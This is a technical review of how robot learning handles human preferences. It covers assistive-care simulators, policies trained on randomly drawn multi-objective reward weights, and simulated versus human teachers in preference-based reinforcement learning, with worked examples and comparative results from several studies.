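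Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, removed the assumption that the robot knows what the patient wants. They used the *Assistive Gym* tasks and three of its penalties, for spillage, force applied away from the target, and high force. The simulated patient learned from the task reward and these penalties, while an ordinary robot learned from the task reward alone.

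The four kinds of patient tested on the feeding task had very different weights, ranging from 0.005 to 5 for high force and from 0.1 to 10 for spillage. One patient hated spills but hardly minded force, and another cared little about any of the three. The table shows averages over the four patients, and penalties closer to zero are better.

| How the robot learned | Spillage | Force off target | High force | Success |
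|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward as the patient | −0.41 | −0.76 | −2.10 | 100% |
| Task reward only | −2.67 | −1.42 | −4.65 | 98.8% |
| Task reward plus inferred preferences | −0.65 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 100% |

Without the patient's preferences, the robot succeeded almost as often, but its spillage penalty was more than six times as large and its two force penalties about twice as large. Success rates alone would show almost none of this difference. The difference in the high-force penalty is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists that penalty as −18.58 for what appears to be the same task-only policy.

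The method in the last row adds two components to the robot. One predicts how the patient's joints will move over the next half second to a second, so that the robot can plan for the movement. The other estimates how much the patient cares about each cost. It uses the costs incurred in recent training attempts to sample weights that would explain the behaviour, assuming that the patient's movements reflect what the patient wants. The robot then trains on the task reward plus the estimated preference reward, and the preference reward counts for more once the robot succeeds reliably.

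Predicting movement alone raised the patient's total reward from 109.1 to 118.2, and also estimating the weights added only another 0.4. But without the estimated weights, the spillage penalty was no better than the ordinary robot's. Adding the weights reduced the spillage penalty from 2.90 to 0.65 and the high-force penalty from 4.64 to 0.32.

The full method also raised success from 15% to 60% for washing and from 90% to 100% for drinking, where the spillage penalty fell from 53 to 16.5. In feeding tests on individual robots, however, the PR2 and one other robot pressed slightly more in the wrong places with the method than without it.

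All of these experiments used simulated patients and gave the robot a list of the three things they might dislike, so it only had to work out the weights. A real patient might object to something not on the list, such as a spoon that blocks the view of the television, and no set of weights on spillage and force would capture that.

### Whether a list of costs covers what patients want

There is a reasonable case for writing down patients' preferences. Hardly anyone wants a robot to spill food on them or press a tool hard into their arm, and Qin and colleagues found that a robot trained without penalties for these actions does both more often. Even a rough list of preferences is probably much better than none for a robot that is not yet allowed near patients.

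The two simulators, however, encode some basic preferences differently. A robot that keeps still has no speed penalty in *Assistive Gym*, but in *Assistax*, with the default range, it loses 96% of the speed reward. A scratch of 7 N is below the high-force limit in *Assistive Gym*, but in *Assistax* it would earn only 14% of the force reward even with the most tolerant patient the simulator can generate, who likes anything from 1 to 5 N. Both sets of numbers are plausible guesses, but robots trained on them would behave noticeably differently with the same patient.

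Which preferences are included also depends partly on what the simulator can compute. Spillage has one of the two largest weights in *Assistive Gym*, but *Assistax* leaves it out because it simulates only rigid objects, as liquids and cloth would slow it down too much. Rigid bodies also make the force figures hard to interpret, because real skin and muscle give way under a tool, unlike the simulated human arm.

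Random weights protect against what Pan and colleagues call misweighting, but they don't help when a cost is missing altogether. Neither list includes a warning before the robot touches someone, the direction it approaches from, or whether the patient can make it stop. Adding up costs also lets a good result on one offset a bad result on another, whereas a patient may refuse to use a robot again after one hard jab, however neatly it feeds them.

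Preferences also change. Someone who starts a meal hungry may want to eat quickly and then slow down, but a patient in *Assistax* keeps the same preferences throughout. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) tested a related problem in *Assistive Gym* by moving the itch along the patient's arm during an attempt without telling the robot. Five earlier learning methods earned average rewards of 50 to 115, while a method that learned how the itch tends to move, and when it has moved, earned 231. These averages come from only three training runs, and the location of an itch is more a part of the task than a preference. Still, the result suggests a robot that learns a patient's preferences at the start of a meal should keep checking them.

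The virtual reality study shows a better way to choose what to randomise. Erickson and colleagues learned that torso height and waist movement mattered by watching people use the robot, and then varied those features in training. Nobody studied preferences in a similar way before choosing the ranges in *Assistax*. A robot that pressed on volunteers' arms with known, safe forces could at least help determine whether the limit should be closer to 5 N or 10 N, and interviews with people who receive care could show which costs are missing.

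## Training one policy on randomly drawn reward weights

When nobody can say how much each objective should count, an engineer can leave that decision until after training. At the start of each training episode, a program draws the reward weights at random and gives them to the policy as an extra input, so the policy learns to behave differently under different weights. A person can later change the weights on the robot and see how its behavior changes, without retraining it. *Assistax* draws its simulated patients' preferences in a similar way, but here the robot's operator chooses the weights after training.

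Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the list of weights is a preference vector.

### Keeping the objectives separate

At every time step, the learning algorithm receives m numbers, one for each objective, instead of a single total. A policy π then has m expected returns, J₁(π) to J_m(π). The weights w₁ to w_m are zero or positive and add up to 1, and the policy's overall score is

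score = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + w_mJ_m(π)

Suppose gait A has a return of 8 for speed and 3 for smoothness, gait B has 5 and 6, and gait C has 4 and 5. Gait B beats gait C on both objectives, so it dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and both are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A scores higher when speed has more than half the weight, and B scores higher when it has less.

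To cover the front, the policy must be trained on many different weights. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to 1, which makes all combinations that add up to 1 equally likely. A simple way to do this is to draw m numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total. For example, draws of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 become weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. The weights stay the same until the episode ends.

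The learning algorithm is a modified version of PPO. Standard PPO estimates an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The modified version estimates a separate advantage for each objective and then combines them using the episode's weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_mA_m

If an action has an advantage of +2 for speed and −1 for smoothness, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of +1.4, and training makes the action more probable. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.4, and training makes it less probable. The policy can learn both responses because it receives the weights as an input.

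The algorithm has to combine the advantages before it applies PPO's limit on how far one batch of experience can push an action's probability, as *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose the two weights are equal, so the action above has a total advantage of +0.5, and its probability has already risen past the limit. PPO then correctly stops pushing it. If the algorithm applied the limit to each objective separately, it would block the upward push from speed but not the downward push from smoothness, so the action would become less probable even though it was good on balance.

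### Gait settings and averaged networks

Earlier, *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) randomised the description of the gait and kept the reward weights fixed. It trained a Unitree Go1 with eight adjustable settings: three for the timing between the feet, and one each for step frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and foot lift height. Some reward terms penalised differences between the requested settings and the robot's actual motion. During training, a program picked one of four standard gaits and drew the other settings uniformly from fixed ranges, such as 3 to 25 cm for foot lift.

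The robot trained only on flat ground, but an operator could make it lift its feet higher to climb stairs, crouch to pass under a bar 22 cm off the ground, or widen its stance to brace for a shove. In simulation, trotting at 1 m/s used 24 watts of mechanical power, compared with 35 watts for a policy trained without the gait terms. But the adjustable policy was worse at sprinting on flat ground, and the operator had to know which gait suited each situation. With random reward weights, the operator instead asks for a quality such as more stability, and the policy determines how to move the legs.

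In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) offered a range of trade-offs without drawing reward weights during training. Their work mostly concerns language and image models, but one experiment used a simulated humanoid whose reward was its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions. They trained a "risky" policy with α = 0 and a "cautious" one with α = 1, both starting from the same pre-trained network. They then averaged the two networks' parameters in whatever proportion the user wanted.

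The averaged policies scored above a straight line between the two originals' scores, which is surprising because neural networks are not linear. A policy trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better still, but direct training needs another run for each new trade-off, while averaging needs only the first two runs. Averaging depends on the shared starting point, because networks trained separately from scratch usually end up too different to average.

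### Tuning seven weights on a physical robot

AMOR trains characters to copy human motion capture. Six of its seven objectives reward accuracy, one each for the upper-body joints, lower-body joints, ankles, hand and foot positions, torso orientation, and movement speed. The seventh rewards smoothness by penalising high torques and abrupt actions. These objectives conflict because a robot's body differs from a human's. A recorded dance may require the robot to slide a foot or lean too far, so it has to give up accuracy somewhere.

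Training took about five days on one graphics card, with 8,192 simulated copies of the character. Alegre and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid with 8,192 random sets of weights on each of three motions, and no result dominated another. This is a fairly weak test with seven objectives, because a result only has to be better than another on one of them to avoid being dominated by it.

The more useful experiments were on a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. With equal weights, it danced with much more jitter than in simulation, and raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed a high weight on speed at the start, to build up enough spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day. With a conventional policy, each new set would have required another five days of training.

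Tuning the weights on the real robot also lets a person respond to faults that the simulator does not reproduce. A designer who chooses weights before training has to guess how much extra smoothness the real motors will need, but here the researchers could judge it by watching and listening to the robot.

A policy trained only on equal weights learned faster than the one trained on randomly drawn weights, and its total reward was still higher when training stopped. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training.

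They also trained a second policy to choose the weights automatically. Its reward came from a discriminator that compared the simulated motion with the human recordings, much like the one in the dog experiment. The second policy reduced the average joint error from 10.02° with equal weights to 9.55°. This is a small improvement, but the chosen weights are easy to inspect. For example, the weight on speed rose at the start of a spin, as it had when people tuned the pirouette.

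### Three objectives on top of a fixed gait reward

A random draw over every term in a walking reward would include weights with which a robot never learns to walk. Mousa and colleagues therefore let the operator control only three objectives on a Unitree Go2:

- Tracking rewards the robot for matching the commanded walking and turning speeds.
- Stability penalises vertical speed, tipping and tilt.
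- Efficiency penalises torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action.

Three further terms with fixed weights reward longer steps, penalise uneven use of the feet and keep the joints near a standard posture. Each of the three adjustable weights is at least 0.1 during training, because the robot may have no reason to start walking if the tracking weight is zero.

The researchers tested three other ways of handling the fixed terms. In the table, correlation measures how reliably raising an objective's weight improves the result on that objective (maximum 1). Coverage is the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the policy's results match or beat.

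| Treatment of the gait terms | Falls | Correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 6.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Merged into the three objectives | 16.5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Fourth objective with its own weight | 21.8% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Removing the terms gave the widest coverage but more than doubled the falls, and the settings that favoured efficiency no longer produced a usable gait. A researcher who compared only coverage, a standard measure in this field, would have chosen that version. Giving the terms their own adjustable weight was worst for both falls and correlation. Almost nobody would want the behaviour that results from lowering some of the weights in a walking reward, so those weights are evidently not a matter of preference.

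In a larger simulated test, Mousa and colleagues ran the policy with 100 random sets of weights. Sixty-seven gave results that no other set dominated. For each of the other 33, another set did at least as well on all three objectives and better on at least one. Many of the 67 were close to each other, and applying a 1% tolerance left 37. The correlation was 0.843. The robot fell in 7.5% of attempts, mostly at the more extreme settings. Unlike training, the test included weights below 0.1, which made it harder in one respect. About half of all possible combinations have at least one weight that low.

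A single policy for all settings also seemed at least as reliable as several specialised ones. Across four settings, it fell in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 12.6% for four policies trained separately. The specialised policies did better on stability, but the shared policy did better on tracking and efficiency.

The researchers then ran the same policy on a physical Go2 without further training. They compared equal weights with settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, running five trials per condition. The table shows how the most relevant measurement changed.

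| Favoured objective | Measurement | Same recorded commands | Fast, by joystick | Slow, by joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Energy per metre | −17.9% | −30.4% | −11.3% |
| Tracking | Position error | −24.2% | −25.5% | −38.7% |
| Stability | Largest tilt | −19.4% | −59.0% | −8.7% |

All nine changes are improvements. The largest reduction for each objective comes from a joystick test, in which a person drove the robot and the commands differed between runs. The column with recorded commands is the fairest comparison, with improvements of about a fifth to a quarter.

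The names of the objectives can mislead an operator. The tracking reward is meant to make the robot match a commanded speed, but favouring it increased the speed error in all three tests, from 0.44 to 0.49 m/s with recorded commands. The robot stayed closer to its intended position but used 36% more energy. In the fast test, favouring stability gave a smaller position error (0.92 m) than favouring tracking (1.19 m), so an operator who wants the robot to stay on course at speed might do better to favour stability.

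The researchers chose these settings in advance, and the AMOR team did its own tuning. Neither project tested whether an operator without the researchers' background could find a desired behaviour.

### When caution looks like failure

Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that random weights can interfere with other parts of training. Their Go2 robot carried two stacked, unsecured boxes on a flat board with no raised edges. They trained it on two objectives, moving as commanded and keeping the boxes in place, with weights drawn uniformly.

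Robots usually learn to cross rough ground through a curriculum that moves them to harder terrain once they travel far enough. A robot with most of its reward weight on the boxes walks cautiously and covers less distance, so the curriculum moves it to easier ground as if it were learning slowly. Bora's curriculum for lifting a leg had the opposite fault and kept promoting a policy that had not learned the task.

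The new curriculum scores each objective between 0 and 1 and combines the scores using the robot's own weights:

competence = (movement score)^w_move × (payload score)^w_payload

The same attempt can count as a success under one set of weights and a failure under another. The movement score depends on distance covered, and the payload score on distance covered before a box falls. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 for movement and 0.3 for payload. With a weight of 0.9 on movement, its competence is 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold for harder terrain. With a weight of 0.9 on payload, its competence is 0.33, and it moves to easier terrain. The researchers did not test the new curriculum separately, so its contribution is unclear.

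Many of the reward weights were useless. When the reward weight for the boxes was below 0.4, the robot often dropped them and did worse on both objectives, partly because a dropped box ended the test early. The weights were drawn uniformly, so about 40% of training episodes used weights in this range.

Namura and colleagues also replaced the human operator with a small network that adjusts the reward weights every 0.08 seconds, using only the robot's ordinary body sensors. In one test with a steep slope, it gave the boxes about 0.95 of the weight while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 going up and 0.9 coming down. The physical robot succeeded in 68 of 80 attempts, compared with 54 for a policy trained on one fixed reward. The advantage was smaller in simulation, where the success rates with two boxes were 69% and 65%. The adjustable policy had also trained on twice as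 many simulated robots.

The adjusting network needs its own reward, which has fixed weights on speed and payload. The designer therefore still has to choose a trade-off, although the network can now meet it in different ways on different terrain.

### What a uniform draw assumes

A uniform draw treats all weights alike, but it can sample behaviours very unevenly, because equal changes in the weights can change the robot's behaviour by very different amounts. This matters because people care about how the robot behaves.

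Suppose a robot earns v points for walking at v m/s and loses v² points for the energy it uses, and its top speed is 2 m/s. If speed has weight w, its score is

w·v − (1 − w)·v²

This is highest at v = w / (2(1 − w)), or at the top speed if the formula gives more than 2. The table shows which speeds result when w is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and how they change if the designer first halves the energy penalty.

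| Best speed | Share of draws | Share with half the energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m/s | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m/s | 17% | 17% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 m/s | 8% | 10% |
| 1.5 to just under 2.0 m/s | 5% | 7% |
| 2.0 m/s | 20% | 33% |

The robot moves at less than 0.5 m/s in half of the training episodes. It moves at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, about normal walking speed, in only 8% of them. If nine out of ten customers wanted the robot to keep pace with them, the policy would get little practice at the speed most of them wanted. Halving the energy penalty changes these shares considerably, even though the halving could be just a change of units.

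These scales can vary widely. In AMOR, Alegre and colleagues multiply the penalty on abrupt changes of action by 0.00001 for the simulated humanoid and by 1.5 for the physical robot before applying the weights, so equal weights mean very different things for the two.

The number of objectives also affects how the weight is distributed. With m objectives, the chance that a particular one receives more than half the total weight is 0.5^(m−1), which is 50% with two objectives, 25% with three and 1.6% with AMOR's seven. AMOR therefore rarely trains on weights that suit someone who cares mostly about smoothness. Splitting an objective into several also increases its total weight. AMOR has three objectives for joint angles, which together receive 43% of the weight on average, while smoothness receives 14%. If the designers had merged the three into one, joint angles and smoothness would each average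 20%.

*Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a simulated vehicle that trades off path length against comfort. Seven evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical paths and left a large gap in the Pareto front. The paper's method instead repeatedly adds a weight where the existing solutions could be furthest from the best one. With three objectives, three weights chosen this way gave a typical worst-case error of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for ten uniform weights.

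They then needed simulated users to test how quickly a robot could learn somebody's preferences, and remarked that generating random users "is not trivial". Drawing the users' weights uniformly would have favoured the uniform method, because its own samples came from the same distribution. They drew users from both methods' samples instead, which made the comparison fairer but did not make the users more realistic.

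The same caution applies to any average over random weights. Rame and colleagues compared methods by their expected reward over users with uniformly distributed preferences, and the 0.843 correlation in PROMO also comes from random settings. These figures measure how a policy performs across the range of weights, but they would predict people's satisfaction only if people's preferences were distributed the same way. It would be better to draw the weights from a record of the settings operators choose.

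### Preferences that no weights can express

As with the assistive robots, random weights do not help when the reward is missing a term. Suppose a noisy gait scores 0.90 for tracking, 0.80 for stability and 0.70 for efficiency, and a quiet gait scores 0.88, 0.79 and 0.69. The noisy gait has the higher total reward under every set of weights. Staff on a hospital ward at night might accept the slightly lower scores for less noise, but the quiet gait is not on the Pareto front because none of the reward terms measures noise.

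Reward terms with fixed weights have a similar effect. Rudin and colleagues rewarded longer steps in Legged-Gym partly because they looked better. PROMO includes nearly the same term but fixes its weight, so the designer's preference applies to every operator, and one who prefers short steps cannot ask for them directly. The fall rates suggest that fixing the weight was sensible.

Most walking policies learn to resist being pushed, which is unhelpful if someone wants to lead a humanoid by the hand. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for moving with the person's pull, at a speed proportional to its force. A second reward is for following the joystick. The weights on the two rewards are random in each training episode and always add up to 2.

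With all of that weight on yielding, a person could lead the physical robot with a pull of about 10 newtons. With a policy trained in nearly the same way but without a reward for yielding, the pull had to be more than 25 newtons and often exceeded the measuring device's 30-newton limit. Adjusting that policy's existing weights would not have added a reward for yielding.

In simulation, the robot fell less often with the adjustable policy than with the policy trained without the yielding reward. Under one-second pushes of 40 newtons, it stayed upright in 45% of 20 trials without the yielding reward. With the adjustable policy, it stayed upright in 90% with all the weight on the joystick and 100% with all of it on yielding.

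Even when the reward includes everything a person cares about, a weighted sum can miss the compromise they want. Suppose the joystick asks for 1 m/s while a person holds the robot back so that their pull asks for 0 m/s. With the same kind of bell-shaped reward as in Legged-Gym, the two objectives are

joystick: exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25)

pull: exp(−v²/0.25)

At 0.5 m/s, both rewards are 0.37, so the weighted score is 0.37 for any weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, obeying either side completely scores 0.51, and with unequal weights, obeying the favoured side scores more. The halfway speed is therefore never the best choice under any weights, although it may be what the person wants. A robot that kept switching between stopping and walking at full speed would average 0.51 on both rewards, but the switching would be unpleasant for anyone holding its hand.

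Botros and colleagues note the general limitation that weighted sums miss part of a Pareto front that is not convex. Alegre and colleagues report that the fronts in robot control are typically convex, so the problem may be uncommon. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the robot's speed changed smoothly with the weights. In the example above, replacing 0.25 with 0.6 in both formulas would make the compromise of 0.5 m/s the best speed under equal weights. However, this number sets the width of the curve, which the designer chooses and the operator cannot adjust.

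## Simulated teachers that label behaviour from a reward

Researchers developed preference-based reinforcement learning for tasks whose rewards are hard to write by hand, but they mostly test it on tasks that already have a hand-written reward, such as walking forward. They hide this reward from the robot. A simulated teacher adds up the hidden reward over each of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as better. The learning algorithm has to reconstruct the reward from these labels, and the researchers then score the finished policy with the hidden reward. Cao and colleagues tested their corrected rewards mostly in this way, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uni-RLHF* that several earlier benchmarks for learning from comparisons did the same.

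The results are only informative about people if people label clips roughly as the program does.

### The six teachers in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because earlier work had tested methods on labels without any errors, which no person would provide. The benchmark has one error-free teacher, called the oracle, and five variants that each change one setting. All six run the same program, which handles a pair of clips in four steps:

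1. If both clips have totals below a skip threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than an equal threshold, label the pair a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose a clip at random, using the probability given below.
4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

The probability in the third step is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, β and γ:

P(A preferred to B) = exp βR(A) / (exp βR(A) + exp βR(B))

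R = γ^(H−1)r₁ + γ^(H−2)r₂ + … + r_H

H is the number of time steps in the clip. A large β makes the teacher reliable, and β = 0 makes it choose at random. When γ is below 1, later steps count more than earlier ones.

Suppose that in clip A a robot walks well and then starts to stumble, earning rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over four time steps (B-Pref's clips have 25 or 50). In clip B it recovers from a stumble and earns 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 2.7 for A and 2.6 for B.

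| Teacher | Setting changed from the oracle | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none: β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, thresholds 0 | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 52%, otherwise B |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | A |
| Equal | equal threshold above 0 | tie |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 90%, otherwise B |

The oracle compares the total rewards, 2.7 for A and 2.6 for B, and chooses A. The myopic teacher multiplies the four rewards in each clip by 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 before adding them up, which gives 2.24 for A and 2.31 for B, so it chooses B. The equal teacher declares a tie when the totals differ by less than a threshold, which is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward for a clip of that length. If that average is 2.5, the threshold is 0.25, so the difference of 0.1 counts as a tie. The skip teacher uses the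 same threshold but discards a pair only when both totals are below it, so here it chooses A.

A sensible person might well choose B in this example, because the robot in clip A could be about to fall, and the last moments of a clip are often the best guide to what happens next. B-Pref, however, treats short-sightedness as a human failing. Its myopic teacher gives the last seven steps of a 50-step clip just over half the total weight. That may be too much, but giving every step the same weight is also an assumption about how people judge clips.

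The stochastic teacher's reliability depends on the units of the hidden reward. If every reward were ten times as large, the oracle would give the same label, but the stochastic teacher would choose A 73% of the time instead of 52%. The same β can therefore describe a careful judge in one task and a careless one in another. The mistake teacher has a different oddity, which is that it is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. (The benchmark's appendix lists its ε as 0, which would make it identical to the oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

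Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single variant may match a real person, and their program lets researchers combine the faults. But every simulated teacher starts from the same hidden reward, so even combining all five faults would only make a teacher sometimes fail to report the preferences that reward defines, without giving it different preferences.

### Which errors did the damage

In the benchmark's four tasks, a two-legged robot walks, a quadruped walks, a robot arm presses a button, and a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on these tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without labels, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It also keeps all the robot's past experience and rescores it whenever the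 fitted reward changes.

PEBBLE and PrefPPO both learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, especially with the robot arm.

A few wrong labels can do so much harm partly because of how reward networks are trained. Suppose the network is 99% sure that clip A is better. A correct label adds 0.01 to its training penalty, while a reversed label adds 4.6, as much as 460 correct ones. Training therefore pushes the reward strongly towards fitting the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tried to limit this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. When Lee and colleagues applied the same correction to PEBBLE with 500 labels from the mistake teacher, it made little difference.

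On the quadruped, the skip and equal teachers produced better policies than the oracle. This may be because the oracle always picks a winner, even between two nearly identical clips, so the network learns distinctions that hardly exist. A tie correctly trains it to give the two clips about the same value. In another experiment, the program asked about the pairs for which its reward networks' predictions were least certain. The equal teacher declared more ties, yet the quadruped ended up walking better than when the program chose pairs at random.

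These results are a reasonable guide to which algorithms can cope with errors, but they do not show how many errors people make. Lee and colleagues assumed the 10% error rate rather than measuring it. They also gave PEBBLE up to 20,000 labels on the arm tasks. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to provide that many for one training run.

### Human labels and computed labels compared

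In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled clips themselves and compared the results with those from a simulated teacher, which added up each benchmark's own reward. They trained policies from fixed sets of recordings in which a four-legged robot crossed a maze, one-legged and two-legged robots moved forward, and an arm lifted a cube or put a can in a bin. They gave each set 100 to 1,000 labels, which took ten minutes or less for most sets and one to two hours for the others.

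The human labellers and the program disagreed at rates that the team calls "quite high" on every task. In one pair of maze clips, the program preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, even though that robot was lying on its back. In a pair of walking clips, the program's label did not account for the robot falling over. The human labellers had been given written instructions to mark such clips down, even if the robot had travelled further.

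The disagreement also affected training. The team compared three kinds of reward network. The standard kind scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second has a memory of earlier moments. The new one, Preference Transformer, also has a memory and learns to give more weight to important moments, such as a fall. In the table, maze and walking results are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while arm results are success rates.

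| Reward network | Maze, computed labels | Maze, human labels | Walking, computed | Walking, human | Arm, computed | Arm, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.3 | 20.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| With memory | 39.0 | 24.3 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.3 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The two older networks did worse with human labels than with computed labels on all three groups of tasks. On the walking tasks, the network with memory looked best with computed labels, but Preference Transformer looked best with human labels.

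The walking result is less solid than it looks from the averages. The entire drop for the two older networks came from the one-legged robot, Hopper, whose scores varied by 24 to 41 points (one standard deviation) between runs with human labels. On the two-legged robot, these networks did about as well with human labels as with computed ones, or slightly better. The researchers, who knew the robots and tasks well, did the labelling themselves because they expected labels from online workers to be noisy.

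Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, to label behaviour. Each person received a task description and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers discarded work that agreed too rarely with their own judgements on a small set of test pairs. In a trial on clips of a car turning left, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the workers ended up agreeing with the experts 98% of the time.

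They concluded that crowd labels were competitive with computed ones in most environments. With a standard reward network and IQL, the learning algorithm Kim and colleagues had also used, crowd labels averaged 73.3 on nine walking, hopping and running datasets, against 73.7 for computed labels. With another algorithm, TD3BC, crowd labels did much worse (51.9 against 74.8), but replacing the standard network with a transformer reversed that result (71.8 against 63.3).

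### How both findings can hold

Kim and colleagues counted how often a person and a program gave a pair the same label, while the other study's claim about crowd labels concerns the finished policies. Two sets of labels can differ on many pairs and still lead to similar policies, particularly if most of the disagreements are about clips of similar quality. A reward network mainly needs to learn that walking is better than falling, and it can learn this from either set of labels.

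That does not explain why the policies also differed in one study but hardly at all in the other. Both studies used four of the same walking datasets, so we can compare them directly. On these four, Kim and colleagues averaged 79.6 with computed labels and 62.4 with human ones, using IQL and a standard reward network. Yuan and colleagues averaged 89.1 and 89.5, respectively.

Most of the contrast comes from a single Hopper dataset. On that dataset, switching from computed to human labels lowered the standard network's score from 63 to 12 in the first study but raised it from 70 to 87 in the second. With a transformer, the score fell only from 94 to 85 in the first study but from 64 to 23 in the second. If human labels were just harder to learn from, the standard network's score should have fallen in both studies. It seems more likely that training on this dataset is unstable and that small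 differences in the labels or the network can ruin a run. The standard networks also differed, since Yuan and colleagues combined three of them and limited the size of their outputs.

The filter may matter too, because it removes careless answers but also those of anyone who sincerely disagrees with the researchers. The remaining answers are closer to the opinion of one expert than to the opinions of 100 people. That is probably harmless for a task like driving to a destination, but for a question of taste, such as how lively a robot dog should look, the filter would remove the information the survey was meant to collect.

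### Qualities that a program cannot label

A simulated teacher needs a number to compare, and some qualities have none. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this because it collected labels for several qualities separately. It aimed to let users adjust how a simulated robot moves, for example by asking for a faster walk with a lower torso. One hundred hired workers compared pairs of three-second clips, producing 4,000 labels for each of three robots. For the two-legged robot, Walker, they judged speed, stride length, torso height, which leg it favoured and "humanness", or how much it moved like a person.

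The team also computed labels for the same kinds of clip. Speed and height labels were easy to compute because the simulator stores the position of every body part. They had no formula for humanness, so humanness has only human labels.

A network learned from the comparisons to rate each quality from 0 to 1. A second network then generated movements with whatever ratings the user asked for. To test this, the team requested videos with low, medium and high levels of a quality and asked people to put them in order. For humanness, people ordered the videos correctly 93% of the time for Walker and 73% for a more complicated humanoid. The best of the three simpler methods reached 64% and 28%. People therefore agree on humanness well enough to train a robot, even though nobody could define it explicitly.

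Unlike proxy rewards based on motion recordings or on networks fitted to human ratings, a simulated teacher that labels behaviour from speeds and heights does not draw on real movements or real opinions. A benchmark built on such teachers therefore leaves out judgements of style, for which human labels are most useful.

Both label-comparison studies also used human labels to teach behaviour for which no suitable reward was available. Kim and colleagues used 300 labels to teach Hopper to do two backflips in one jump, and Yuan and colleagues used 200 to teach a two-legged robot to do repeated front flips.

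### Simulated users in 2026

Recent research has moved from one simulated teacher to groups of simulated users with different tastes. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which questions to ask a person. It assumes that the person scores a path by a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and how much of it crosses grass. The program tracks which weights fit the answers so far, finds the best path for each of several candidate sets of weights, and asks about the two paths whose comparison would narrow down the weights most. It can also change the surroundings, for instance by turning a grass path into gravel, if that makes the question more informative.

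To test CRED, the team drew 1,000 random sets of weights, sorted them into ten clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a simulated user. Clustering makes the ten users different from one another. But each centre is an average of about 100 sets, which removes extreme preferences, and the centres still depend on how the designer drew the original weights. The correlation between the rewards CRED recovered and these users' rewards was 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for an arm carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing between streets.

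Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people, whereas few studies of this kind use human participants. However, they told the participants what to prefer: the arm should avoid passing over electronics, and the delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads. They graded the learned rewards against their own weights, in which passing over a laptop counted 20 times as much as passing over fruit. When a few results were poor, they suggested that those participants might not have followed the instructions. If a participant had acted on a real dislike of spilling coffee on the fruit, this grading would have treated that preference as an error. The participants were in effect teachers with a hidden reward, which the researchers had given them in words.

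Even so, tests with people revealed a problem that the simulations had not. In simulation, a competing method that showed random paths in random surroundings was the only method with random surroundings that did not fall behind CRED on the delivery task. With people, it reached a median correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.78 for CRED. Participants also found its questions harder, rating the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for CRED. Its paths did not have to reach the destination, so it was often unclear what the robot was trying to do. This did not affect the simulated users, because a program can add up the features of a path whether or not the path makes sense. The people answered only six questions per task, which may account for some of the difference.

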